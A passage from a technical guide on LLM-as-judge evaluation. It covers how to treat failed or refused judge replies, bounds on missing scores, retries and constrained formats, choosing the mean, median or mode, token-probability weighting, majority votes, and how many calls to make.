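The earlier judge opens with praise in 70% of its replies and with a complaint in the rest. Its scores average 7.6 after praise and 5.4 after a complaint, or 6.94 overall. If the complaints run long and half of them hit the length limit before the score, 85% of replies are valid and the valid scores average 7.21. The failed replies would have averaged 5.4, so the bias is 0.15 × (7.21 − 5.4), or 0.27. Making a thousand calls would not reduce this bias, because it would only give a very precise estimate of 7.21.

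F is unknown here but well defined, because each reply would have reached a score with a higher length limit. A refusal, however, was not going to end in a score. A different prompt or a forced format might produce a number, but that number would belong to the new settings. Both F and the bias are therefore undefined for refusals. The mean of the valid scores then describes only the replies that contain a score, and the refusal rate is a separate result.

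If every call fails, as with the two safety questions in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, V is undefined as well, and the item has no mean at all. (Methods that read a judge's score probabilities directly face a similar problem, because some of the probability may fall on tokens that aren't scores.)

Xu and colleagues dropped the failed replies and gave two arguments that this did no harm. The first was that the mix of failure types was almost the same for the original answers and for the versions with misleading notes or a different tone, whose scores they were comparing. This doesn't show that the failed replies would have had the same scores as the valid ones. The second argument, that fewer than 3% of replies failed, is stronger because a low failure rate limits the bias whatever the missing scores are.

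### Bounds on the missing scores

When F has a meaning but no known value, the evaluator can calculate the mean twice, using the lowest and highest values F could take. In the ten-call example, the nine valid scores add up to 62. If the missing score were 1, the mean of all ten would be 6.3. If it were 10, the mean would be 7.2. The difference between the two means is the failure rate times the length of the scale, here 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

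The earlier figure of 6.2, which came from coding the missing score as 0, is below both bounds. The bounds don't account for sampling error, so the standard error of 0.42 is additional uncertainty. More calls don't bring the bounds closer together.

Stronger assumptions give tighter bounds. If the missing score were between 4 and 8, like the other nine, the mean would be between 6.6 and 7.0. The tenth reply praised the explanation at length, so a score of 1 seems unlikely. But an evaluator who chooses the assumption after seeing the reply can influence the result.

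Counting a failure as a zero can make sense when the model that failed is the one under test. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of questions that people find easy, counts refusals as failures on the grounds that models should not refuse such basic tasks. Counting a judge's refusal as a zero, however, lowers the score of the chatbot being judged because of something the judge did.

In the study by Jain and colleagues, fourteen models voted on whether feedback for student programmers was valid, and 9.7% of their votes were missing because JSON fields were absent or mismatched. Feedback needed eight votes in favor to count as valid, so a missing vote had the same effect as a vote against. The largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 14.8%. Repairing the labels cut the missing votes to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8%.

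A comparison between two conditions needs bounds on both averages, because the missing scores could raise or lower either average. For Llama-3.1-8B, Xu and colleagues found that an emotional tone lowered the average score from 5.84 to 5.77, and a note saying that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered it to 4.28. With 2.6% of scores missing in each condition, the effect of tone could be anywhere from −0.30 to +0.17, so even its direction is uncertain. The note would still lower the average by between 1.29 and 1.75.

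Uneven failure rates make a comparison harder to trust. In Temkit's study, 9.71% of replies were unreadable when the item came first in a conversation, against 6.29% when it followed mostly "no" verdicts. Temkit filled in the unreadable replies in the way that would most weaken the effect, then in the way that would most strengthen it. The estimate moved from −0.17 to −0.025 in the first case and −0.32 in the second. It stayed negative, but its size could be anything from negligible to almost double. Temkit considers both extremes implausible, because every unreadable reply would have to lean the same way.

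When fewer calls fail, the range can be narrow enough to ignore. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations by AI models, lost 3.1% of its 6,840 calls. One of its main percentages was 39.0%, with bounds of 37.8% and 41.0%.

Working out what the missing scores would have to be to reverse a result can also help. If chatbot A has a mean of 7.0 with no failures, and chatbot B has a mean of 7.2 with a validity rate of 90%, B stays ahead unless its failed replies would have averaged less than 5.2. If B's valid scores are rarely below 6, the missing scores are fairly unlikely to reverse its lead.

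### Rounding, retrying and forced formats

The evaluator can round an irregular score to the nearest allowed value instead of rejecting it. The dental study allowed five scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, but 8.0% of Qwen3.8-27B's scores fell between these values. DeShong and colleagues rounded them, with ties going up. Rounding could change a score by at most 0.125, and the largest change in any judge's mean on any criterion was 0.015.

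Rounding works here because the reply is unambiguous, but it is a bad idea for scores outside the scale. A judge that writes "Score: 85" on a scale from 1 to 10 may be using a scale from 0 to 100, and rounding to 10 would turn a good score into a perfect one. Bellibatlu and colleagues never round a malformed reply to the nearest label.

Retrying replaces each failed reply with a new call, and repeats this until a valid score arrives. It fills the gaps in the data, at the cost of extra calls, but it doesn't remove the bias. Let q(s) be the probability that a single call returns the valid score s. These probabilities add up to p, the probability of any valid score. The first valid score is s if the first call returns it, or if the first call fails and the second returns it, and so on:

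q(s) + (1 − p)q(s) + (1 − p)²q(s) + … = q(s)/p

This is also the share of s among the valid scores when the evaluator drops the failures. Both methods estimate V, with the same bias of (1 − p)(V − F). In the example with the long complaints, retrying would still give 7.21.

The two methods can give different results when scores are averaged across several items. Suppose one answer has a mean of 8 from ten valid scores out of ten, and another has a mean of 4 from five valid scores out of ten. Averaging all 15 scores gives 6.67, because the second answer counts half as much. Retrying until each answer has ten valid scores gives 6.0. Averaging within each answer first also gives 6.0, without any new calls.

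Retries can fail too. DeShong and colleagues reran the missing items at temperature 0 and found the same outputs missing. If the retry uses a different prompt, such as "reply with the number only", its scores come from a different distribution and shouldn't go into the same mean without a note. A cap on retries keeps persistent failures visible. *Hearsay or Fact?* resamples a failed reply once and records it as missing if the retry also fails.

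A constrained output format prevents formatting errors as the judge writes. At each step, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the format and rescales the others. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* recommends that future studies have the provider enforce a format in this way, which would bring parsing failures close to zero.

However, a format that allows only numbers can hide a refusal. Suppose that when the score is due, the judge has a 20% probability of beginning a refusal, 48% of writing "7" and 32% of writing "8". If the format allows only the numbers 1 to 10, the probabilities become 60% for "7" and 40% for "8". The mean is the same as if the evaluator had dropped the refusals, but the validity rate is now 100%, and the evaluator can't tell from the scores that the judge would have refused one call in five. If the format has an explanation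 field before the score, the judge might write there that it can't assess the answer and then have to give a number anyway.

The format can avoid this by allowing "cannot score" as a value. The parser then counts that reply as a refusal, and the evaluator still avoids malformed replies.

A constrained format can also do better than dropping or retrying invalid replies. If it limits the length of the explanation, the long complaints in the earlier example would all get a score. The mean would return to 6.94 if the shorter explanations led to the same scores. They may not, so it's worth comparing the constrained and free formats on items where both work.

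### What to report

The evaluator should write down the parsing rule before collecting the scores. It should cover ranges, fractions, numbers off the scale, the number of retries, and how to treat replies that still fail. Some problems only appear in real replies, so a small trial run helps. *Hearsay or Fact?* revised its rule after a trial on separate development items, and also reported the share of replies that the earlier rule could parse. If the rule has to change after the main run, the evaluator can apply both versions to the stored replies and report both results, as Temkit did.

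The report should then give the number of calls requested and the number of valid scores, with separate counts for refusals, replies that hit the length limit, empty replies and other format errors. It should count first attempts separately from retries. These counts are most useful for each system under comparison. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two chatbots ten times:

| Outcome | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
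|---|---|---|
| Valid scores | 990 | 930 |
| Refusals | 0 | 40 |
| Length limit | 6 | 22 |
| Other format errors | 4 | 8 |
| Calls requested | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The overall validity rate is 96%, but chatbot B has seven times as many failures as chatbot A. Counts for each item may explain why. If the 40 refusals are ten on each of four answers about medicines, those four answers have no mean, and B's average covers only 96 questions. The evaluator can compare the chatbots on the 96 questions that both have scores for, and say that the comparison leaves out the four about medicines. Bellibatlu and colleagues similarly compared three Claude judges on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings.

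The report can be much shorter for a single item. For the ice answer, it would list ten calls, no retries, nine valid scores, one finished reply without a number, a mean of 6.89, and bounds of 6.3 and 7.2.

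## Combining the valid scores into one number

The nine valid scores for the ice answer have a mean of 6.89, and their median and mode are both 7. The three summaries can differ much more, as with the scores 5, 5, 7, 8 and 9, which have a mode of 5 and a median of 7. The best choice depends on how serious an error of each size is.

### Matching the summary to the cost of an error

A loss function measures how bad it is to report the number a when the true value is Y. One error of 4 points adds as much loss as sixteen errors of 1 point under squared error, (Y − a)², and as much as four under absolute error, |Y − a|. Exact-match loss is the same for every wrong number, however close it is to Y.

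The mean has the lowest expected squared error. To prove this, let μ be the mean of Y and split the error into two parts:

Y − a = (Y − μ) + (μ − a)

Squaring both sides and averaging over Y gives

E[(Y − a)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + 2(μ − a)E[Y − μ] + (μ − a)²

The middle term is zero because Y − μ averages zero. The first term is the variance of Y, which doesn't depend on a. That leaves (μ − a)², which is smallest when a = μ.

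The median has the lowest expected absolute error. Suppose we report a number *a*. Raising *a* slightly increases the error for every value below it and reduces the error by the same amount for every value above it, so this helps as long as more than half of the probability lies above *a*. If only an exact match counts as correct, the chance of being wrong is one minus the probability of *a*, so the mode is the best number to report.

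*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the three summaries differ. A model predicts a customer's star rating of a keyboard from a one-line review calling it suitable for fast typists. The model assigns 30% probability to 1 star, 30% to 3 stars and 40% to 5 stars.

| Reported rating | Chance of an inexact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
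|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | 60% | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| 3 (median) | 70% | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 100% | 1.44 | 2.76 |

The mean never matches exactly, because no customer can give 3.2 stars, but it has the lowest squared error.

Here Y is the customer's rating, and the model's probabilities stand in for the true probabilities of each rating. The proof also works if Y is the judge's own next score, so the judge's average score is always the best squared-error forecast of that score. It is the best forecast of a human's score only if the judge's probabilities have the same mean as the human scores.

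The mean also suits ranking. Lukasik and colleagues cite a proof that ordering items by their mean score is optimal if the penalty for putting two items in the wrong order equals the difference between their true scores.

### Regression-aware inference and training

Lukasik and colleagues' method, regression-aware inference, samples several replies and computes whichever summary statistic suits the loss. They tested it on three sizes of PaLM-2, a Google model from 2023, with 16 samples per item. They used root mean squared error for rating the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, and mean absolute error for predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews.

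| PaLM-2 size | Similarity error, temperature 0 | Similarity error, mean | Star error, temperature 0 | Star error, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 1.078 | 1.028 | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| S | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.301 | 0.285 |
| L | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.294 | 0.291 |

The matched summary had a lower error in every case, but the gains were smaller for larger models. Lukasik and colleagues point out that larger models sometimes spread their probability over fewer answers, so averaging helps less. The researchers computed the summaries in the table from samples weighted to imitate a temperature of 0.25.

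Later work changed how the judge is trained. Standard training rewards a model only for the probability it gives the correct score token, so if the correct score is 1, the penalty is the same whether the model favors 2 or 5. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) trained judges to write an explanation and then predict a score from 1 to 5. The predicted score is the mean of the five possible scores, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them after the explanation. The training loss combines the squared difference between this mean and the reference score with the usual loss on the text of the explanation.

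With Mistral-7B as the base model, TRACT's scores had an average correlation of 0.650 with the reference scores on four test sets, compared with 0.557 for standard training with explanations. Much of the difference comes from how the score is read. In a variant with the standard penalty and explanations written by the model itself, a single decoded score had a correlation of 0.521, while the weighted mean had a correlation of 0.617. However, a weak judge's weighted mean can still correlate poorly with the reference scores. Without any extra training or explanations, Mistral-7B's weighted mean had a correlation of only 0.247.

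*REAL* (2026) extends this approach to reinforcement learning, which allows the model to explore different explanations during training.

### When outliers matter

One extreme value can move the mean a long way but barely affects the median. In *OmniPred*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to predict experimental results, such as a machine-learning system's accuracy with particular settings. The model writes a number as a sign, some digits and a power of ten, so 72.5 becomes +, 7, 2, 5 and 10⁻¹. If it writes 10¹ instead of 10⁻¹, the number becomes 7,250. With 63 samples of 72.5 and one of 7,250, the median is still 72.5 but the mean is about 185.

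Song and colleagues took 64 samples per prediction and measured absolute error as a share of each experiment's range of results. On a large set of real tuning experiments, the average error was 0.15 for the median, 0.22 for the most probable sample and 0.23 for the mean. On artificial functions that the model had learned almost perfectly, all three had an error of 0.01. Song and colleagues suggest that outliers explain the median's advantage, but absolute error favors the median even without outliers, so they may not explain the whole gap.

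Valid ratings can't include an outlier like 7,250. On a scale from 1 to 10, changing one of n scores can move the mean by at most 9/n points. In the ten-call example, the lowest of the nine valid scores is a 4. Removing it would raise the mean from 6.89 to 7.25 and leave the median at 7. Changing it to a 1 would lower the mean to 6.56.

Outliers matter more with fewer calls. For example, the scores 7, 7 and 1 have a mean of 5 but a median of 7. Outliers also matter when a comparison is close. If another chatbot's answer has a mean of 7.1, a single 4 can determine which answer ranks higher.

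Reading the reply that gave the 4 is more useful than automatically switching to the median. If the parser picked up the wrong number, the evaluator can correct it. But the low score may reflect a real mistake in the answer. Suppose an answer says that ice is denser than liquid water, and 30% of the judge's replies identify the error and give a 3, while the rest give a 7. The mean over many calls is about 5.8, but the median is 7, the same as for an answer that always gets a 7.

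The median can also be unstable when scores are whole numbers. If a judge gives 7 and 8 equally often, the median of nine scores is 7 half of the time and 8 the other half. The mean of those nine scores is between 7.3 and 7.7 about 80% of the time.

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. Dropping the highest and lowest of the nine ice scores leaves a mean of 7.14. But trimming, like taking the median, can discard a low score that the judge gave for a good reason. For ratings on a short scale, the mean is usually the better default, and the median is worth reporting too when the two are far apart.

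### Weighting scores by token probability

Repeated calls estimate probabilities that the model has already computed. If the evaluator can see these probabilities, one call may be enough. The score is then the weighted mean

Σ s × p(s) / Σ p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of the token for score s, and both sums run over the allowed scores. For the earlier judge that gives 7, 8 and 6 with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, this is 7.2.

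Wang, Zhang and Choi say that *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), an early method for evaluating text with GPT-4, pointed out the benefits of a weighted mean but didn't compare it with the mode. If the service doesn't reveal the probabilities, the evaluator can estimate them from repeated samples. Twenty calls that return twelve 7s, six 8s and two 6s also give a mean of 7.2. Another twenty calls would probably give a slightly different mean, with a typical error of 0.13.

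Services usually report the natural logarithms of the probabilities. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, describe a reply in which GPT-4o-mini gave a journal article three stars out of four. The score was the fourth of the reply's five tokens. At that position, the log-probabilities were −0.0032 for "3", −5.7532 for "2" and −9.8782 for "4". These correspond to probabilities of 99.68%, 0.32% and 0.005%, which give a weighted mean of 2.997.

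Many services restrict access to the probabilities. In spring 2025, Thelwall and Yang requested the five most probable tokens at each position from OpenAI's service, while Google's Gemini returned no probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports a limit of 20 tokens on a commercial service. Five tokens may be enough for a four-point scale, but even 20 can leave out many scores on a scale from 0 to 100. If the listed scores hold 95% of the probability and average 70, and the other 5% is on unlisted scores, the full mean could be from 66.5 to 71.5.

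Scores that take more than one token are another problem. Some models write "10" as "1" followed by "0". If the first digit is "9" with probability 50%, "8" with 30% and "1" with 20%, and the "1" is always the start of "10", then counting it as a score of 1 gives a mean of 7.1 instead of the correct 8.9. To separate 1 from 10, the evaluator needs the probability of the token after "1", which the service reports only if the judge wrote "1". A scale from 1 to 9, as in the study by Wang, Zhang and Choi, avoids this problem.

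With an open model, the evaluator can instead feed in each allowed number and compute the probability of all its tokens. Lukasik and colleagues did this for eleven evenly spaced similarity scores from 0 to 5, using three sizes of FLAN-T5, another Google model. The mean of sampled scores had a slightly lower error than this method at every size. The researchers suggest that sampling may cover the most probable outputs better than a fixed set of values.

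Some of the probability may also belong to tokens that aren't scores, such as the start of a refusal. Dividing by Σ p(s) removes that share, just as dropping failed replies does. *Auditing the Judge* rescales yes-or-no verdicts in the same way, dividing the total probability of all tokens that mean yes by the total for yes and no. A single sampled verdict loses most of this information, because a yes at 51% looks the same as a yes at 99%.

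*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a study of how to keep unwanted traits out of trained models, sets a minimum total probability for scores. Its judge rates answers from 0 to 100, and the code adds up the probabilities of all the listed tokens that are whole numbers. If the total is below 25%, the code returns no score and treats the reply as a refusal or another failure. Otherwise it returns the weighted mean. The rule is lenient, because an answer still gets a score if the judge would produce a number in only 30% of its replies.

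The evaluator should therefore report the total probability on scores as well as the mean. For the earlier judge that begins a refusal 20% of the time and otherwise writes 7 or 8, one call gives a weighted mean of 7.4 and an estimated validity rate of 80%. If the judge writes an explanation first, the estimate applies only to replies that begin with that explanation.

### What one explanation leaves out

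The same limit applies to the score itself. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for scoring image and video captions with GPT-4o, writes the expected score as an average over all the explanations the judge might give:

E[S] = Σ p(R) × E[S | R]

S is the score, R is an explanation, and E[S | R] is the weighted mean score given that explanation. A single explanation is enough only if this mean is nearly the same for every explanation, and *G-VEval* found that it was in its experiments.

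The law of total variance shows how much a single explanation can miss:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | R)] + Var(E[S | R])

The variance of the score is the sum of the average variance within an explanation and the variance between the mean scores of different explanations. Probabilities read after one explanation estimate only the first of these.

The judge in the earlier example opens 70% of its replies with praise and the rest with a complaint. Its scores average 7.6 after praise and 5.4 after a complaint, with a variance of 0.24 in each case. The difference between the two averages adds 0.7 × 0.3 × 2.2², or 1.02, which makes the total variance 1.26. The token probabilities from a single call that opens with praise give a mean of 7.6 and a spread of 0.49, while the judge's actual mean is 6.94 and its spread is 1.12.

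The evaluator can combine the two methods by sampling several explanations, taking the weighted mean after each and averaging the results. This removes the random variation from sampling the final digit. The variance of an average over n explanations is then 1.02/n, compared with 1.26/n when each call gives one sampled score, so nine calls using the weighted mean are about as precise as eleven using sampled scores.

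The saving is larger when the score can still vary after the judge writes its explanation, and it disappears when the explanation determines the score. If the judge writes no explanation, the variance between explanations is zero, so a single call gives the whole score distribution, apart from small numerical differences between calls.

Chiang and colleagues tried averaging scores over several explanations. This barely changed TRACT's correlation, but the correlation of a judge with standard training rose with the number of explanations. TRACT with one explanation still did better than the standard judge with several. Repeated sampling may have given the standard judge some of the information that TRACT already got from the token probabilities.

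### Mean against mode

Wang, Zhang and Choi computed both the mean and the mode from token probabilities, and the mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. The comparisons covered four judges (GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B), three prompt formats and five groups of questions, with and without an explanation before the verdict. Each question came with two answers, and a judge earned one point for favoring the one people had preferred and half a point for a tie.

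With pointwise scoring, the mean did better in 33 of 40 cases. The table gives the accuracy for pointwise scores without explanations. RewardBench contains 2,985 such pairs, and the MT-Bench figures use only pairs on which all human raters agreed.

| Summary | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 80.5% | 72.2% | 71.9% |
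| Median | 84.6% | 80.2% | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| Mean, rounded | 85.2% | 80.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.5% |

Rounding the mean to a whole number removes most of its advantage over the mode, which suggests that the advantage comes mainly from breaking ties. On RewardBench, the modes of GPT-4o's scores for the two answers were equal in 17% of pairs, and the mean favored the right answer in 72% of those. A tie counts as half a point, so breaking these ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points.

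The mean is therefore most useful for comparing answers of similar quality, and makes less difference if the result has to be a whole-number grade. A finer scale didn't solve the mode's problem with ties. When the scale went from 9 points to 99, ties rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o and fell only from 35% to 24% for Llama.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried lowering each mean according to how far the judge's scores extend below it, which penalizes answers that the judge sometimes scores very low. This adjustment raised accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama, but made almost no difference on MT-Bench.

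Asking judges for an explanation before the score often lowered accuracy. When the format asked for numeric scores and the mean was used to combine them, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. On RewardBench, Llama's pointwise accuracy was 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without one. GPT-4o's average spread within a reply, converted to the 9-point scale, was about 0.3 points with an explanation and 0.8 without.

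Wang, Zhang and Choi read these probabilities after one explanation written at temperature 0, so the figures leave out the variation between explanations. Averaging over several explanations might recover some of the lost accuracy. Three of the judges were small models, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer models trained to reason.

### Probabilities against repeated scores

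Thelwall and Yang compared token probabilities with repeated scoring on 96,800 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework 2021, a national review in which experts rate research from one to four stars. GPT-4o-mini scored each article from its title and abstract. The ratings of individual articles had been destroyed, so Thelwall and Yang checked each of the model's scores against the average rating of the department that submitted the article.

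They tested three approaches, with five calls per article for each of the two new ones:

| Approach | What GPT-4o-mini returned | How the score was computed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated scores | a score, often after a discussion | average of the scores |
| Token probabilities | a score and nothing else | mean weighted by token probability |
| Stated percentages | a percentage chance for each star rating | mean weighted by the percentages |

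Token probabilities gave the highest correlation with the departmental averages in 24 of 34 fields, and these fields contained 98% of the articles. The overall improvement over repeated scores was slight. The prompt for repeated scores let the model discuss the article first, while the prompt for token probabilities was shorter. The shorter prompt doesn't explain the gain, because when Thelwall and Yang used it and took only the most probable score, the correlation was lower than with repeated scores.

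The token probabilities closely matched the model's actual scores, but asking the model to state the percentage for each score worked much worse. In the health and life sciences, more than half of the replies gave the same figures: 10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four. Yet for articles with those figures, more than 90% of the scores from ordinary prompts were three stars.

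Token probabilities can change between identical calls. For one article, five calls gave weighted means of 3.10, 3.18, 3.08, 3.18 and 3.08. Two of the replies had the same text, but the probability of three stars was 82% in one and 92% in the other. A few repeated calls are therefore useful even when probabilities are available.

The study measured whether the scores put articles in the right order, not whether the scores were too high or too low. Its results support using token probabilities to rank articles, since one call gives information that would otherwise take several, but they don't show that an article with a weighted mean of 3.1 deserves 3.1 stars.

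### What a majority vote discards

Evaluation software often chooses a summary by default. In Inspect, a widely used package from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), each repeated run is an "epoch", and a "reducer" combines the scores for one item. The default reducer is the mean, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. Some of the alternatives give quite different results for the nine ice scores:

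| Reducer | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 6.89 |
| Median | 7 |
| Mode | 7 |
| Majority | no score, because only four of the nine are 7 |
| Max | 8 |
| Collect | a list of all nine scores |

The maximum tends to rise with the number of calls, so it isn't a fair way to compare items with different numbers of valid scores. "Collect" keeps all the scores, so the evaluator can calculate other summaries later.

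Inspect combines the scores within each item before averaging over items, as UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains. This gives every item the same weight even if some have fewer valid scores. But Inspect keeps only the metadata from an item's first epoch, so a custom measure that reads scores from metadata would leave out the scores from later epochs.

The evaluator should mark a judge's unreadable reply as unscored rather than as "no answer". Inspect's standard conversion turns a "no answer" grade into 0, and the mean reducer in the documentation uses that conversion.

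*Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a majority vote over pairwise comparisons treats a 5–4 result the same as a 9–0 result. A simple average would keep the difference. If a vote for A counts as +1, a vote for B as −1 and a tie as 0, the means are 0.11 and 1.

The researchers, who work at Google, developed a method that also takes ties into account. They count votes instead of reading token probabilities, because the judge's verdict is almost settled once it has written its reasoning. If a, b and t are the numbers of votes for A, for B and for a tie, and n is the total, the method calculates

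margin = ½ ln[(a + 1) / (b + 1)]

tie evidence = ln[(t + 1) / (n + 1)]

It then gives A a weight of exp(u), B a weight of exp(−u) and a tie a weight of exp(η), where

u = β × margin

η = η₀ + γ × tie evidence

Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives three probabilities. The evaluator estimates β, η₀ and γ from a small set of human-labeled comparisons, which in this study was 5% of the items.

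The method then picks the verdict with the lowest expected absolute error, which is the median of the three-way distribution. It therefore picks A if A's probability is above 50%, B if B's is, and a tie otherwise. For example, if β is 1 and η is 0, a 5–4 result gives a margin of 0.09 and a 36% probability for A, so the verdict is a tie. A 9–0 result gives a margin of 1.15 and a 71% probability for A, so A wins.

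Dadkhahi and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on two translation tasks and six tasks from RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. An error of 1 means confusing a win with a tie, and an error of 2 means picking the wrong winner. These are the average errors on three of the tasks:

| Task | Majority, 4 votes | Majority, 12 votes | Google's method, 4 votes | Google's method, 12 votes |
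|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.506 | 0.497 |
| Factuality | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| Following precise instructions | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.451 | 0.414 |

Google's method had the lowest error on all eight tasks. On all six RewardBench 2 tasks, the majority vote became less accurate when the number of votes rose from 4 to 12. A likely reason is that with more votes, the result reflects the judge's tendencies more closely, including how often it declares a tie. The tie rate can depend on small details of the prompt. In a separate test, Gemini's tie rate was 12.4% with one wording and 37.6% with another.

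The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from keeping the full vote counts, because Google's method also learns from human labels and the majority vote doesn't. An alternative that averaged the votes and used the same labels to choose a cutoff for ties would have helped to separate the two effects, but the main comparison didn't include one. The fitted values usually transferred poorly between the translation and RewardBench 2 tasks, so an evaluator would need human labels for each new kind of task.

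## How many samples to draw

The right number of calls depends on whether the evaluator needs a precise score for each item or a precise average over many items. An evaluator can make a single item's score more precise only by making more calls about that item, but adding new items usually improves an average more than repeating calls does.

### The margin for one item

If one score has variance σ², the sum of n independent scores has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the mean has variance σ²/n and a standard error of σ/√n. About 95% of the time, the mean falls within 1.96 standard errors of the judge's long-run average. To get a margin of m with a spread of s, the evaluator therefore needs

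n = (1.96 × s / m)²

The nine valid scores for the ice answer have a spread of 1.27. A margin of 0.5 requires 25 valid scores (24.8, rounded up). If 90% of replies are valid, getting 25 valid scores takes about 28 calls (25 ÷ 0.9).

| Margin | Valid scores | Calls at 90% validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 28 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 112 |
| 0.1 | 620 | 689 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many scores. The call counts yield the required number of valid scores only on average. If replies fail independently, there is a 31% chance that 28 calls will give fewer than 25 valid scores. Planning 31 calls lowers that chance to 3%.

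The multiplier of 1.96 applies when the evaluator knows the true spread. If the evaluator estimates the spread from the same few scores, Student's t-distribution gives a larger multiplier. For nine scores it is 2.31, which increases the margin for the ice answer from 0.83 to 0.98. With this correction, a margin of 0.5 requires 28 valid scores instead of 25.

Comparing two answers takes more calls, because both means are uncertain. In a study by Yagubyan, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each scored two good answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times. The typical spread for one answer was about 0.60 on a 10-point scale, while the gap between the two answers averaged only 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. With n scores per answer and a spread of s, the margin for the difference between two means is 1.96 × s × √(2/n). Reducing it to 0.36 would take 22 scores per answer, and reducing it to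 0.19 would take 77.

### How well a few calls measure the spread

The sample-size formula needs a value for the spread, but a few calls give only a rough one. If scores follow a normal distribution, the estimated variance has a standard deviation of σ²√(2/(n − 1)). A small percentage error in the variance is about twice the percentage error in its square root, so the relative error of the spread is roughly

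1 / √(2(n − 1))

The standard error of the estimated spread is about 35% of the spread for five scores, 24% for ten and 13% for thirty. For the nine ice scores, the 95% confidence interval for the spread runs from 0.86 to 2.43, so estimating the mean with a margin of error of 0.5 could take anywhere from 12 to 91 valid scores.

Ratings are whole numbers on a short scale, so the normal distribution is only an approximation. It works badly when a judge occasionally gives a very different score. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 7 in 95% of replies and a 3 in the other 5%. The true spread is 0.87, but 60% of sets of ten calls contain only 7s. In those sets, the estimated spread and standard error are both zero, although the sample mean of 7 is 0.2 points too high.

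Pooling variances across items helps if the evaluator wants the judge's typical spread. Five calls on each of 30 items give 30 variances, and their average has 30 × 4 = 120 degrees of freedom, compared with 4 for a single item. The relative error of the estimated standard deviation falls to about 6.5%, though the pooled figure can hide large differences between items.

Readers can easily mistake the standard error for the spread when a study calls it a standard deviation. In *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*, Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score photographs of university lecture boards from 1 to 10, and ran one image 5,000 times. For readability, the model gave 4,324 nines and 676 eights, a spread of 0.34. For visual elements, it gave 66 nines, 3,041 eights and 1,893 sevens, a spread of 0.51.

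The researchers then drew random subsets of these runs and reported that the "standard deviation" fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N. In the caption of their graph, they call it the standard deviation of sample means, which is the standard error, not the spread of the scores.

Hirschenberger and colleagues chose 50 runs per image because the curve of standard error looked nearly flat from there. But the error falls as 1/√N, so quadrupling the runs always halves it, and the curve has no natural stopping point. For one image, 50 runs give a standard error of 0.05 for readability and 0.07 for visual elements. Four runs would be enough for that image if a margin of half a point is acceptable. Other images may need more. When the researchers ran one board from each of 32 courses 150 times, the spread in readability ranged from zero to 12.8% of the mean.

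### Stopping early

Because items differ so much, sampling each one only until its scores settle saves calls. But this can bias the result, since a few scores can agree by chance.

Suppose a judge gives an answer a 7 with probability 80% and a 3 with probability 20%, for an average of 6.2. The evaluator makes three calls, stops if the scores all match, and otherwise continues to ten. The first three scores will all be 7s 51% of the time. On average, the reported mean is 6.47, which is 0.27 too high. More than half of the reports would also show a spread of zero.

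The mean is biased here because the rare scores are all on one side. If a judge gives 6 and 8 equally often, sampling is as likely to stop early on 6s as on 8s. The errors in the mean then cancel on average, but the reported spread is still too small.

A similar problem arises when comparing two answers. Suppose both have the same long-run average score. An evaluator who tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of calls, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of wrongly concluding that they differ.

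The simplest solution is to use a pilot only to choose the number of calls, then make that many fresh calls and report those. Requiring a minimum number of calls before the first check also helps. In the example, raising that minimum from three to ten would lower the chance of seeing only 7s from 51% to 11%.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) treats allocating calls as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm uses the results so far to decide which item to score next. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices. This approach could save many calls, because for a margin of 0.5, an item with a spread of 0.3 needs two scores and an item with a spread of 1.5 needs 35. However, the algorithm has to estimate those spreads from the scores, so it needs some safeguard against stopping early on items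 whose first scores agree by chance.

### How many votes a verdict needs

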